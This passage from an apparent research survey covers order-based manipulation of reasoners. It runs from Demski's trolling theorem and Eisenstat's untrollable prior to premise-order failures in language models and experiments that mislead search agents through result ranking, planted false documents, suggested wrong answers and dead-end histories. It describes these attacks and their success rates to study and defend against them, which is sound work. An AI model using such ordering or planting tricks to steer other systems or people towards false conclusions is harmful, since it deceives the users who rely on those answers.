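Suppose the mathematician considers b 50% likely whether or not x is true. The troll's "if x then b" lowers the odds of x from 4 to 1 to 2 to 1. If the mathematician then learns "if not x then b", the odds return to 4 to 1, because the two theorems together are equivalent to b, which has no bearing on x. So the troll's manipulation works only while the mathematician lacks the second theorem. One commenter on Demski's post suggested that a prover that always presented such pairs together would keep the mathematician's belief within a certain range.

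The attack therefore works like the order attacks in the opening section, where the reasoner stops too soon. The mathematician has to use its belief before the balancing theorems arrive. Demski points out that the manipulation works on many sentences that someone will later prove or refute, as well as on those that nobody ever can. Until a sentence is settled, the mathematician can be arbitrarily wrong about it.

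If theorems keep coming forever, their order can also keep some of the mathematician's probabilities from ever settling. Demski proved this for a slightly different mathematician, which updates on the fact that a theorem is provable and trusts Peano arithmetic's proofs (a trust that, by Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic can't fully justify for itself). The troll takes any endless sequence of theorems and inserts extra ones that push the probabilities of certain sentences back and forth, arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1. If the original sequence already contained every theorem, the insertions only make some theorems appear earlier.

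### Modelling whoever chooses the theorems

A sensible mathematician might notice that all the recent theorems count against x and wonder why. *Filtered evidence*, a short Alignment Forum entry, defines the term as evidence that someone selected because it supports or opposes a hypothesis. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) describes a clever arguer whose job is to sell a box that might contain a diamond. The arguer must tell the truth but can leave things out. Boxes with diamonds are more likely to have a blue stamp, so the arguer mentions that this box has one. The buyer needs to consider what the arguer would have said about an empty box and what he has left out about this one.

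Someone raised a similar point with Demski in a discussion at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. If a person shows you balls from a ball pit, your conclusion about the colours should depend on whether they picked the balls at random. A mathematician who expected the troll to present evidence against x would have little reason to change its mind when that evidence arrived. Demski hoped for a related defence, in which a successful troll would need more computing power than its target.

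In May 2016, Demski showed that predicting the troll isn't enough. Suppose a troll goes through all the theorems b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on in a fixed order, showing "if x then b₁", then "if x then b₂", and continuing in this way. Each conditional multiplies the odds of x by the probability of the new b, given x and all the earlier ones. A mathematician who had spotted the pattern would give each new b a probability close to 1, so each conditional would hardly change the odds. If those probabilities approached 1 fast enough, their product might never fall below some positive level.

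The product falls towards zero, and so do the odds of x. If the product levelled off above zero, a program could again separate theorems from refutable sentences, which is impossible. Suppose it levelled off at 0.30. Once it had fallen to 0.31, the mathematician would have to give every theorem a probability of at least 0.30/0.31, or about 0.97, given x and the conditionals shown so far. Every refutable sentence would have a probability of at most about 0.03, so a program could use these probabilities to tell the two kinds apart.

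This troll doesn't need to know anything about P. Even a mathematician with far more computing power who is very good at spotting patterns can't both remain computable and predict all the theorems well enough. But not knowing P makes the troll slower. A troll that knows P can halve the odds with every theorem, whereas this argument puts no limit on how many theorems the simple troll needs.

The mathematician can still protect itself by proving theorems faster than the troll. If it already knows b, it learns nothing from "if x then b". But if it chooses what to prove by guessing what the troll will show next, the troll still controls its search order.

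Demski returned to the problem in a March 2020 post about filtered evidence. When a speaker, Carol, asserts X, a careful listener should update on both X and the fact that Carol said it. This means asking why she said it. According to the discussion of the post, the answer could, in the worst case, depend on everything Carol will say in the future.

Demski stressed that the problem remains even if the listener has a perfect model of Carol. Suppose Carol recites the theorems of Peano arithmetic one after another, which a short program could do. The listener may consider the hypothesis that she does exactly this and says only true things. Given this hypothesis, every theorem must have probability 1 and every refutable sentence probability 0. No computable listener can work out those probabilities, even though it could easily run the program that generates Carol's statements.

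### Eisenstat's untrollable prior

In January 2018, Demski published a way round the theorem, due to Sam Eisenstat, in *An Untrollable Mathematician*. Eisenstat's prior, the probability assignment the mathematician starts with, works as follows:

1. Give every sentence a positive weight, with all the weights adding up to 1.
2. Draw sentences at random according to these weights, and write them in a list.
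3. Skip any sentence that contradicts the list so far by the logic of "and", "or" and "not" alone.
4. The probability of a sentence is the chance that it appears somewhere in this endless list.

Demski had used a similar construction. Eisenstat's new idea was to treat the list as the order in which the mathematician learns things. When a theorem t arrives as the seventh item, the mathematician updates on "the seventh sentence in the list is t", rather than just on "t is true". The mathematician can compute the resulting probabilities to any accuracy in finite time.

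As long as the list so far doesn't settle x, either x or "not x" could be the next sentence drawn. The probability of x therefore stays between the weight of x and 1 minus the weight of "not x", whatever order the theorems come in.

A small example shows why the position matters. Suppose x and "not x" have weights of 0.10 each. Three other sentences, b₁, b₂ and b₃, and their negations have weights of 0.05 each. To keep the example simple, ignore how all the remaining sentences affect these. The troll shows "if x then b₁", "if x then b₂" and "if x then b₃". The second column shows what happens if the mathematician updates only on their truth, and the third what happens if it also updates on their positions:

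| Theorems shown | Probability of x, updating on truth alone | Probability of x, updating on position too |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.31 |

After the first theorem, the Eisenstat mathematician imagines drawing further sentences. Drawing x makes x true. Drawing "not x" makes it false, and so does drawing "not b₁", because x implies b₁. Drawing b₁ leaves x and "not x" equally likely. The probability of x is therefore (0.10 + 0.05 × 0.50) / 0.30, or about 0.42. Each further theorem adds another sentence that would make x false if drawn, but the weights can't total more than 1, and x keeps its weight of 0.10. The troll can therefore never push the probability of x below 0.10.

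Eisenstat's prior also guarantees that the mathematician's probabilities settle in the long run, whatever order the theorems arrive in, and that where they settle depends only on which theorems eventually arrive. This is because, for any sentence x, there is a large finite set of other sentences such that the mathematician is almost certain x or "not x" will come up before any undecided sentence outside the set. A finite set of sentences can have only finitely many logical relations, so the mathematician eventually learns all the relevant ones it will ever learn. After that, a new theorem can hardly change the probability of x.

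Mercier and colleagues (2026) are still unsure how to define a computable probability function that "learns logically". They suggest that, at a minimum, someone who has learned A and "A implies B" should be certain of B. Eisenstat's prior meets this requirement because it respects the logic of "and", "or" and "not".

### What the bounds leave open

The bounds give little protection to most sentences. Since the weights add up to 1, at most 100 sentences can have a weight of 0.01 or more. The bounds allow the probability of any other sentence to fall below 0.01, and for all but finitely many sentences they allow it to swing between less than 0.01 and more than 0.99. Someone who chose the weights could protect a short list of important sentences, but arithmetic contains infinite families of similar sentences, and there is no natural reason to protect some members of a family and not others.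 Even a protected sentence's probability can change a lot. For example, with weights of 0.10 on each of x and "not x", the bounds would allow the earlier example's fall from 0.80 to 0.11.

The long-run guarantee doesn't help a mathematician who has to act next week, either. A mathematician using this prior doesn't learn from the troll's behaviour. After seeing a thousand theorems chosen to count against x, the mathematician still expects the next sentence to be a random draw with the original weights. In the ball-pit comparison, the mathematician never concludes that someone is showing them only the blue balls. This fixed expectation also keeps the probability of x from falling below its weight.

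*Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, a February 2018 post by Appel, proposes a way to make the prior learn patterns. It replaces the fixed consistency check with a growing pool of small programs, each of which accepts or rejects possible continuations of the list within a time limit. Programs that reject what has already happened drop out, so the mathematician could learn, for example, to trust a machine that has always output true sentences.

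Appel found problems with this approach. A program may accept the list for a long time and then reject both x and "not x". The mathematician would therefore come to expect that even a reliable rule will eventually stop applying. The prior is also hard to combine with ordinary sequence prediction, because it requires either x or "not x" to appear within a known time, while an observer may reasonably expect neither to appear for a very long time.

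Another way to avoid trolling is to give up strict Bayesian updating. *Logical Induction* introduces a reasoner called a logical inductor, which sets a price for each sentence, as if it were a stock, while a slow process reveals theorems. Classical arguments for Bayesian reasoning require that nobody can devise a series of bets that is certain to make the reasoner lose money. Demski and Garrabrant explain that someone who has worked out more consequences can always devise such bets against a limited reasoner, so logical induction considers only bets based on consequences that are quick to compute. Logical inductors can't be trolled in the original sense. A survey from September 2026, *Math for AI safety*, still presents logical induction as one way to assign probabilities to unproved statements.

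### Reasoners that choose their own proofs

Demski worries less about outside trolls than about mathematicians "trolling themselves". A reasoner that proves its own theorems also chooses what to prove next, and its choices might accidentally have the same effect as a troll's. For instance, the theorem provers described earlier choose clauses by age and weight, regardless of whether the resulting theorems give a balanced picture of x.

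Such a bias could also reinforce itself. In the model from *On the mechanical creation of mathematical concepts*, a mathematician's current beliefs guide what they explore next. Someone who doubts x might look mainly for its strange consequences. Each one they prove would further lower the odds they give x, and the growing doubt might encourage them to look for more. This could happen even if every theorem were true and nobody intended to mislead.

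Demski's post leaves open whether there are principles for choosing which proofs to look at next. This is difficult partly because Demski saw a good reason to keep Bayesian updating despite its weakness. An agent that planned ahead would want its future self to update on proofs this way, so an agent with a different rule might rewrite itself to adopt Bayesian updating, even if that made it easier to troll. But in *Questioning GLS-Coherence*, from June 2016, Demski called the model of limited rationality behind this argument "highly questionable", partly because of the trolling theorem.

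Human mathematicians also choose for themselves what to prove, and Demski and Garrabrant observe that mathematicians don't seem to find mathematical uncertainty harder to handle than uncertainty about the world. If so, mathematicians may have useful habits for deciding what to prove next that nobody has yet turned into a rule for a machine.

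## Premise order in language-model reasoning

Under Bayes' rule, the mathematician in the previous section reaches the same beliefs from a given set of theorems, whatever order they arrive in. Language models don't have that protection. A model can produce a valid proof when a prompt lists the premises in one order and a wrong answer when it lists the same premises in another.

### Why order can matter

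A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Each new token depends on the prompt and on what the model has written so far. Suppose an alarm is on, and the model has to work out whether the manager wakes up. It gets the same three rules in one of two orders:

| Proof order | Reverse order |
|---|---|
| If the alarm is on, the door locks. | If the guard comes, the manager wakes up. |
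| If the door locks, the guard comes. | If the door locks, the guard comes. |
| If the guard comes, the manager wakes up. | If the alarm is on, the door locks. |

When the rules are in proof order, a model can reach the answer by going down the list once and applying each rule as it comes. When they are in reverse order, the first pass establishes only that the door locks, because the other two rules don't apply yet when the model gets to them. It needs a second pass to establish that the guard comes, and a third for the manager. With 12 rules in reverse order, this method would take 12 passes.

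Real models can look back at any part of the prompt, so they don't have to apply the rules in the order listed. They can also start from the question and work backwards (the manager wakes up if the guard comes, the guard comes if the door locks), and the reverse order is ideal for that. But a model that follows the list in order will reach rules that don't apply yet. It may then give up, or write down the missing fact as if it were true.

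Most language models also use causal masking, which means that the computation for each token can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. In the right-hand column, the model processes the rule about the manager before it has processed anything about the door. The reasoning it writes afterwards can make up for this, because those tokens can draw on the whole prompt.

### The 2024 experiments

Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, tested four models on larger versions of this problem. Each problem listed facts and rules (known in logic as definite clauses), such as "if X and Y, then Z", with made-up words in place of real ones. The conclusion always followed, and the model had to prove it step by step. An answer counted as correct only if the whole proof was valid.

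To measure disorder, the researchers used Kendall's tau, which compares every pair of rules with their order in the proof:

τ = (pairs in the same order as in the proof − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Proof order gives τ = 1 and the exact reverse gives τ = −1. Swapping the first two of three rules gives (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. Twelve rules form 66 pairs, so τ = 0.5 means 16 or 17 pairs are reversed.

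The table gives the share of valid proofs for problems that needed 12 rules, with 200 problems for each order:

| Model | τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0 | τ = −0.5 | τ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 96.5% | 76.0% | 82.0% | 84.5% | 84.0% |
| PaLM 2-L | 88.0% | 74.5% | 65.5% | 59.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 30.0% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 16.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

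All four models did best when the premises followed the order of the proof, but they differed on other orders. GPT-4-turbo did better with the exact reverse order than with a mild shuffle, which fits the idea that it sometimes reasons backwards. PaLM 2-L got steadily worse as the order moved further from that of the proof.

Rules that the proof didn't need made the problems even harder. With ten of them added, PaLM 2-L proved about 36% of the 12-rule problems in proof order and 16% to 20% in shuffled order. Putting the useful rules at the beginning, middle or end of the prompt made almost no difference, so the harm came from their order relative to each other.

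Chen and colleagues sorted the failures into three types. The model either wrongly claims that the conclusion can't be proved from the premises (a wrong refutation), invents a rule, or invents a fact. At τ = 0.5, GPT-4-turbo wrongly refuted 10.5% of the conclusions, invented facts in 11.5% of cases and invented rules in 2.0%. The researchers think models invent facts because they tend to use rules in the order listed, and make up the missing fact when the next rule doesn't apply yet.

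These error types matter differently to an attacker. A proof that relies on an invented fact can still reach the right conclusion, and in these tests the conclusion was always true. A proof checker of the kind described earlier would reject the proof. Only wrong refutations clearly changed the model's verdict. For GPT-4-turbo, they rose from 0.5% in proof order to 10.5% at τ = 0.5, then fell to zero in reverse order. The damage from a wrong refutation depends on whether someone reads "cannot prove it" as "no", as with a theorem prover that times out.

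### Word problems that someone reordered to cause failures

The same researchers also built R-GSM, a set of 220 school-level arithmetic problems, each in its original wording and with its sentences reordered. In one problem, Thomas withdraws $1,000 in $20 bills, loses ten bills on the way home, spends half of the rest, triples his money, and changes it all into $5 bills. The correct answer is 240 bills. When the sentence about the lost bills came near the end, all four models got the problem wrong. One worked through the other steps first, then subtracted ten $5 bills and answered 290.

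GPT-4-turbo's accuracy fell from 94.1% on the original problems to 85.0% on the reordered ones, and GPT-3.5-turbo's from 67.3% to 51.8%. In 45% of the cases where GPT-4-turbo solved the original but not the reordered version, it failed because it missed the order in which events happened.

These drops probably overstate the effect of random reordering. To help with the rewriting, the researchers wrote a program that tried different orders until the model failed. They could then use that order if it left the correct answer unchanged. This resembles a weak attack by someone who can query the model but changes only the order of a few sentences and doesn't mind which wrong answer results.

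### Newer models

More recent models are less sensitive to order on some tasks, particularly when they reason at length before answering. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, described queues of 4 to 1,024 people with statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob", and asked which of the two people at the ends was in front. They changed the prompt in several ways and also sent the original prompt a second time, which shows how much the answers vary by themselves:

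| Second prompt | GPT-4.1: correct | GPT-4.1: same answer as before | GPT-5: correct | GPT-5: same answer as before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 93.4% | 96.4% | 95.0% | 93.7% |
| Statements in a new order | 93.2% | 92.6% | 93.6% | 91.1% |
| Every statement reworded ("Bob is behind Amy") | 84.1% | 80.2% | 82.4% | 81.4% |

Reordering changed 3.8% of GPT-4.1's answers and 2.6% of those from GPT-5, which ran at minimal reasoning effort. These figures subtract ordinary variation, as the order-swap test in the opening section does. Accuracy hardly changed, and rewording did far more harm.

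But this was an easy test of order. Both orders were random, so the test doesn't show how much a model would gain from proof order. A model could also answer the question without following the chain, because a single statement about the person at either end is enough.

Another result from the same work suggests that order can still have a large effect. The prompts also listed everyone's names, and an earlier version of the test accidentally listed them in queue order. Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, scored 90.5% with those lists and 77.3% with shuffled ones, so it was apparently using the order of the names as a clue. An attacker might be able to push the model towards a particular wrong answer by listing the names in a misleading order, but Jiang and Zhai didn't test that.

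Longer reasoning removed most of the inconsistency. The researchers gave GPT-5.4 pairs of prompts that differed in both order and wording. The model gave the same answer to both prompts in 79.2% of pairs without reasoning, 96.0% with low reasoning effort and 99.4% with high effort. It used an average of 3,455 reasoning tokens on the changed prompts and 2,052 on the originals at high effort. Even at that setting, accuracy on queues of 2,048 people fell from 94.0% on the original prompts to 65.0% on the changed ones, though the researchers also chose the rewordings differently for these queues.

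On harder puzzles, clue order still affects the accuracy of smaller open models that reason before answering. In *RiddleBench* (2025), shuffling the clues lowered QwQ 32B's accuracy from 42.47% to 35.77% on family-relation puzzles and from 17.66% to 13.97% on seating puzzles.

Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, gave four open reasoning models lists of conditions, each requiring at least one of two things to be true, and asked whether all the conditions could be met at once. Shuffling the list significantly changed accuracy in every family of problems tested. In one family it improved accuracy, perhaps because the original order grouped related conditions and led the models to commit early to a wrong pattern. Moving only the condition that linked the two halves of a problem made no significant difference.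 The models often restated the problem as an unordered set of conditions before solving it, so an attacker may achieve little by moving a single premise.

The same change in order can also help one model and hurt another. *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (2025) reports that shuffling witness statements raised GPT-4o's score by about 8 points and lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by about 16. GPT-4o worked through the statements from top to bottom in both orders. In *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), putting the specific premise before the general one raised Code Llama 13B's score on one type of inference from 0% to about 80%, but lowered GPT-4 Turbo's. An attacker may therefore need to know which model will be used in order to choose a harmful order.

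### Proposed causes

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a survey by Song, Han and Goodman (2026), lists three sources of such biases: habits in the human writing that models learn from, causal masking, and later training on the judgements of human raters, who have their own biases. Chen and colleagues had suggested similar sources without testing them.

The evidence for causal masking is perhaps the most direct. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) found that models answer multiple-choice questions about a passage much less accurately when the question and options come before the passage. Causal masking would explain this gap, because the model processes the options before it has seen the passage they refer to. This format may be rarer in training data, especially in instruction-tuning examples, but that seems to explain little of the gap. The gap was nearly the same in nine models with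 and without instruction tuning, and showing them five worked examples in the rarer format improved accuracy by only 3.1%. The models could also still recall the options, so forgetting them doesn't explain the gap.

If masking and word position are the cause, a different design should remove the effect. *Set-LLM* (2025) describes a modified language model that provably gives the same output whatever the order of its inputs, with no loss of accuracy.

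Order seems to matter more while a model is working out the steps than when it reads them afterwards. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) took finished chains of reasoning, shuffled the lines and asked models for the answer. Shuffling did not change the accuracy of GPT-OSS-120B or DeepSeek-V3.1 on a set of difficult science questions.

A model can register the order of premises and still reason accurately. In *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, Tao (2026) compared 16 small models on problems whose rules came in 50 different orders. The more accurate models distinguished the orders more clearly in their internal representations, with three rank correlations ranging from 0.62 to 0.86. This evidence is only correlational, and the weakest of the three correlations became inconclusive once Tao controlled for model size.

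### When reversing the premises helps

Suppose someone tells you that Ann is either quiet and clever, or tall and athletic, and then that she is quiet. Many people conclude that Ann is clever, but this doesn't follow, because she could be quiet, tall and athletic without being clever. According to the erotetic theory of reasoning, people treat the first premise as a question with two possible answers and the second as a reason to pick the answer it matches, so they drop the other answer too early. If "Ann is quiet" comes first, there are no alternatives to drop yet.

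In *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025) used a program based on this theory to generate 383 problems that should produce a specific fallacy, and gave them to 38 models. They then reversed the premises. GPT-4.5 correctly answered 68% of the problems on which it had previously committed the predicted fallacy, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 50% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 37%. The effect was statistically significant for 27 of the 38 models. Some of these fallacies might have disappeared if the researchers had asked again in the original order, so the percentages probably overstate the effect of reversal.

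A defender can therefore sometimes avoid a mistake by reordering the premises. But the program predicted the wrong conclusion before any model was given the problem, so an attacker could use the same theory to choose and order premises that favour a particular false conclusion. Richardson and colleagues weren't attempting an attack, and their generator determined the content of the premises as well as their order.

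### Attackers who choose the order

Most experiments so far show models failing to reach the right answer. An attacker who wants a particular conclusion needs more than that, unless the question has only two possible answers, in which case making the model miss the right one is enough to produce the other.

Two attacks use order alone, though neither reorders the premises of a proof. In *The Power of Order*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026) rearranged the rows and columns of tables that language models answer questions about. They left out questions whose answers depend on the layout, such as what the first row contains. A table with eight rows and eight columns has about 1.6 billion possible layouts, too many to try, so their method starts with a blurred layout in which each row is partly in several places. It adjusts the blur step by step to make the correct answer less likely, then rounds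 the result to the nearest real layout.

Finding harmful layouts requires access to a model's internals, but Dong and colleagues report that layouts found on one model also work on others, so the attack is more practical than the conflicting results on shuffled premises suggest. They searched only for layouts that make the model miss the correct answer. The same search could presumably find layouts that make a chosen wrong answer more likely.

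The other attack, in *PEARL* (2025), reorders the worked examples in a user's prompt. Trying every order succeeded against LLaMA-3-8B on more than 50% of the samples in one dataset and more than 80% in another. A small network trained to propose harmful orders did nearly as well with fewer attempts.

An attacker can also state the answer they want, and where they put it can affect whether the model repeats it. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) gave the model Qwen-2.5-7B arithmetic problems along with correct reasoning that lacked its final step. The model repeated a wrong answer 2% of the time when it appeared at the top, before the question, and 59% of the time when the same kind of wrong answer came as the final step.

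That may be because the correct reasoning was already written, so an early wrong answer could not influence it. In the planning experiments described earlier, by contrast, agents made their own plans after reading the misleading content, and the attack worked better the earlier they read it. *Beyond Content Safety* (2026) mentions a type of attack closer to those experiments, the Preemptive Answer Attack, which plants a false premise in the model's reasoning to bias its conclusion.

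A model can reason its way to the right answer and still give a wrong one. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) examines such cases in Qwen3-32B, which occurred mostly when the user had suggested a specific wrong letter. In 84% of these cases, the right letter was still the model's most likely next token immediately after the reasoning. The suggestion caused the harm without any change to the order of the premises.

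## Research agents and the order of search results

A research agent has to find its own material, unlike the model in the experiments on premise order, which had all its material in the prompt. The agent often answers after reading only a small part of what it could have found, so the order of search results can affect which documents it reads as well as how it weighs them.

### The search loop

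Ye, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *EcoGEO*, describe a web agent's work as a loop. At each step the agent does one of three things:

- Search: it writes a query and receives a ranked list of results, each with a title, a link and a snippet (a short preview of the page).
- Open: it picks any link it has seen so far, either in the results or on a page it has already opened, and receives the text of that page.
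- Answer: it stops searching and writes its answer from everything it has seen.

An outsider who can publish web pages can influence almost every part of this loop. A page's title and snippet help determine whether the agent opens it, and its text may shape the agent's answer. The agent can follow links on the page, and its next query may include names it first saw there. The agent may also stop searching if the page seems to settle the question.

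Agents often don't search more when their search results are misleading. In the opening section's experiment, which made a fabricated article the top result, Shah and Ozgur found that GPT-5 averaged 6.61 tool calls per question with the article and 6.45 without it. The questions were still answerable, since people using the same search tool on a sample of 50 questions got 93% right with the article, compared with 98% without it. But stopping early doesn't explain every failure, because GPT-5 sometimes read five or six articles, including truthful ones, and still gave the false answer.

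### The same three documents in two orders

Unlike Shah and Ozgur, Xiao and Yu isolated the effect of position, using an order-swap test. Their program generates fictional worlds, each with a question and 19 to 29 documents of one or two sentences. The names are invented, so a model can't answer from memory. In one world, the question is who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. Three documents support the right answer, Ines Ashdown, two support a decoy, Maren Morrow, and 15 are irrelevant.

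The agent's first search returns three documents: one for the right candidate, one for the decoy, and an irrelevant one. The results page differs between the two conditions only in whether the right candidate's document or the decoy's comes first. The agent may make only three tool calls, including searches and opening documents, so after one search it can open both candidates' documents but nothing more.

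Xiao and Yu ran ten models on 200 such worlds. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model answered with the decoy when the decoy's document came first. For comparison, they also gave the models all five relevant documents in full, with no searching, and changed which kind of document came first.

| Model | Effect of order while searching | Effect with all evidence supplied | Declined to choose while searching |
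|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | +66.0 | +0.5 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +45.5 | 0.0 | 8% |
| Qwen3-Next | +34.5 | +7.5 | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +33.0 | −1.0 | 41% |
| Claude Opus 5 | +26.0 | 0.0 | 3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +21.3 | +0.5 | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +16.5 | 0.0 | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +15.0 | 0.0 | 14% |
| Claude Fable 5 | +9.6 | 0.0 | 27% |
| GLM-5 | +7.6 | 0.0 | 89% |

The effect during search is statistically clear for every model except Fable 5, which returned so many empty responses that even the direction of its effect is uncertain. GLM-5's effect is small partly because the model rarely committed to an answer.

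With all the evidence in the prompt, only Qwen3-Next showed a clear effect. But this comparison changes more than whether the model has to search. A model that sees all five documents can count three for the right answer and two for the decoy, whereas an agent that has opened one of each has no majority. The most sensible response may then be not to choose, and an agent that does choose may be using order as a tie-breaker, as some planners do when several states have the same score. Xiao and Yu therefore say that the comparison concerns the whole setting, not any single part of it.

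### What happens after the agent opens the right document

Claude Opus 5 and MiniMax M2.5 failed in different ways. Opus 5's failure was close to the plain form of an order attack. When the decoy came first, Opus 5 opened the right document in only 58 of 200 runs. It never adopted the decoy in those runs, but did in 43% of the other 142.

MiniMax M2.5 opened the right document in 181 of the 200 runs but adopted the decoy in 66% of those. GPT-5.6 Sol opened it in 193 runs and adopted the decoy in 69% of those. These agents had seen both sides, so making them open more documents would probably not have helped much. GLM-5 also usually opened the right document, but when it did, it adopted the decoy only 4% of the time.

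These comparisons are only descriptive, because the agents chose which documents to open. The snippets also often revealed part of a candidate's name, so an agent could learn something about a document without opening it. The researchers counted an answer as adopting the decoy if it was wrong and contained the decoy's full name. This rule occasionally included answers that favoured someone else. Removing the misclassified answers they found lowered Opus 5's order effect from 26 to 23 points.

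### When rank makes little difference

Rank hardly mattered, however, in a test of longer searches. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents that search over many rounds and then write a report. They planted documents that supported a false conclusion and counted how many reports endorsed it. A single planted document raised the average endorsement rate from 0% to 54.7%. Agents endorsed the false conclusion in 66.2% of reports when the planted material was at the front of the results, 65.5% when it was spread through them and 64.5% when it was at the back.

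In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) also found that rank made little difference. They tested whether planted pages could get an agent to recommend a particular product or service. The attack succeeded more often when more distinct sources agreed, but repeating the same source didn't help.

The number of documents an agent can read may explain the contrast with Xiao and Yu. An agent that reads most of a results page will reach the planted document wherever it is, like the reasoner in the opening section that tests every hypothesis, but an agent with three tool calls has to choose which documents to read.

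An earlier version of Xiao and Yu's experiment supports this explanation for at least one model. In that version, the program checked the three-call limit only once per turn, so agents could exceed it by sending several calls together. The order effect for Opus 5 was 7 points under that rule and 36 points when the program checked every call. For the other nine models, the same change altered the effect by at most 8 points, so a tight budget isn't the whole explanation.

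### Planting a hypothesis before the search

An attacker may also be able to influence the search before the agent sees any results. In another of Xiao and Yu's experiments, the user's question ended with a wrong guess, such as "I believe the answer is Maren Corvane, but I'm not sure — can you check?" Each world contained three documents for each candidate. Firsthand records supported the right candidate, while later records supported the wrong one. The agent was allowed eight tool calls.

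The wrong guess clearly reduced the accuracy of six of the nine models that Xiao and Yu could analyse. The table gives the drops in percentage points from the models' accuracy on the same questions without a guess.

| Model | Drop in accuracy | Drop in runs that retrieved evidence for the right answer | Drop in runs that opened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 |
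| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The two GPT models mostly failed to retrieve the opposing evidence. The share of Luna's queries that contained the guessed name rose from 14% to 79%, and a keyword search for a name returns documents about that person. This makes it hard to tell whether Luna was looking for support for the guess or just repeating a word from the question. Qwen3-Next usually retrieved the opposing documents but often did not open them. The other three models opened them almost as often as before and still made more mistakes.

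Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss, but all three were sensitive to the order of results. A model that resists one kind of influence therefore may not resist the other.

The agent's trust in the user could also explain the harm from a wrong guess, since a correct guess generally improved accuracy, by as much as 30.5 points. When the agent had to state its own hypothesis before searching, the effect was smaller and less consistent. An outside attacker would have to get the guess into the user's question or the agent's notes, and Xiao and Yu didn't test whether a web page could do this.

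### Getting an agent stuck on a dead end

Xiao and Yu also tested whether a history of failed work keeps an agent following the wrong lead. In one question, the agent must find the organisation founded by the curator of the Norwick Trials. It can identify the curator through a delegation to the event, but following the organising committee leads only to an unrelated company.

The researchers gave each agent a ready-made history of ten searches along the dead end, then let it continue for 12 tool calls. They counted a change of direction if at least one new search returned mostly documents from the productive route. Since a long history might itself be distracting, they compared the results with those from an equally long history of irrelevant searches.

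Qwen3-Next changed direction in every run without a history, in 87% of runs with the irrelevant history and in 23.5% with the dead-end history. So the dead end itself accounted for 63.5 points of the drop. Seven other models showed smaller effects of 3.6 to 17.4 points, and MiniMax M2.5 showed none. Whether the notes described the work as the agent's own or someone else's made no detectable difference. These figures measure whether agents changed direction, which doesn't guarantee a right answer.

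In a more realistic variant, the agents did all the searching themselves, but the first five results pages favoured the dead end. Many agents never got past those pages. Qwen3-Next reached a normal search in only 12.5% of runs and Sonnet 4.6 in 21.5%, compared with 99.5% for Opus 5. Most models usually changed direction once they reached a normal search. An attacker who controls only the first few results pages may therefore succeed because the agent answers or uses up its calls before it sees any others.

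### Telling the agent to look for opposing evidence

One possible remedy is to ask the agent to question its leading hypothesis. Xiao and Yu tested two such instructions on six models that had received a wrong guess. The first was to search for evidence against the leading hypothesis, and the second was to open at least one source for each candidate the agent had seen. The table shows the changes in percentage points relative to a wrong guess with no added instruction.

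| Model | "Search for evidence against": accuracy | Opened opposing evidence | "Read both sides": accuracy | Opened opposing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +40.0 | +39.5 | +21.0 | +21.0 |
| GLM-5 | +30.1 | +1.5 | +11.2 | +0.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +30.0 | +34.0 | +16.5 | +20.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | +23.0 | +22.5 | +1.5 | +4.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | +0.5 | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −10.5 | +7.0 | −12.5 | +4.0 |

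For every model that had lost accuracy, an instruction to search for opposing evidence worked better than an instruction to read both sides. One likely reason is that an agent can't read a candidate's documents if its searches never returned any. GLM-5 was already opening the opposing documents, so the instruction seems to have changed how it used them. MiniMax M2.5 opened more opposing evidence but became less accurate, so a defender can't judge such an instruction by how much more the agent reads.

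Xiao and Yu describe these tests as exploratory. They ran the tests only with planted guesses, so it is unknown whether either instruction would reduce the effect of result order. All their experiments used tiny documents and a simple keyword search, and language models graded the answers.

### True documents about a different question

The decoys described so far were false, either in the real world or in their fictional ones. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lazy Grounding*, misled agents with documents that are true but answer a slightly different question. One question asks how many new academic staff joined the University of Hong Kong in 2024, and the correct answer is 123. A planted document gives 108, correctly labeled as the 2023 figure, and one agent answered 108.

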